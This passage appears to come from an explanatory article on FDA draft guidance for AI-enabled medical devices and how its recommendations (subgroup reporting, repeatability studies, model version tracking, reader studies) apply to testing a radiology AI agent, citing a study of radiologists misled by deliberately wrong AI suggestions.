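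The draft isn't binding. FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance, which it intends to publish as resources permit. Blue Goat Cyber, which advises device makers on security, still described the guidance as a draft on October 22, 2026.

Several of the draft's other recommendations match parts of the protocol. The draft recommends that manufacturers submit their study protocols and statistical analysis plans, and that they report results for subgroups, because good overall performance can mask poor performance in some patients. It also says that repeatability studies can help reviewers understand how uncertain a device's outputs are. For an agent, rerunning unchanged cases would be a simple repeatability study.

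FDA also wants to know which version of a model the manufacturer tested and how it differs from the one on sale. This is harder to track for an agent than for a single classifier. A hospital might replace the grounding tool, or the company that hosts the central model might update it, and either change could affect how the agent responds to a shifted box. The draft suggests a diagram of how the outputs of several models combine. Such a diagram would at least show which parts of the robustness test to repeat after an update.

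For software that helps clinicians read images, the draft describes the usual main evidence as reader studies, which compare clinicians working with and without the device. A robustness test of the agent alone can't show whether a radiologist would catch its new errors. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% otherwise. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The hospital could run a smaller version by showing its own radiologists the cases that the agent got wrong after a change.
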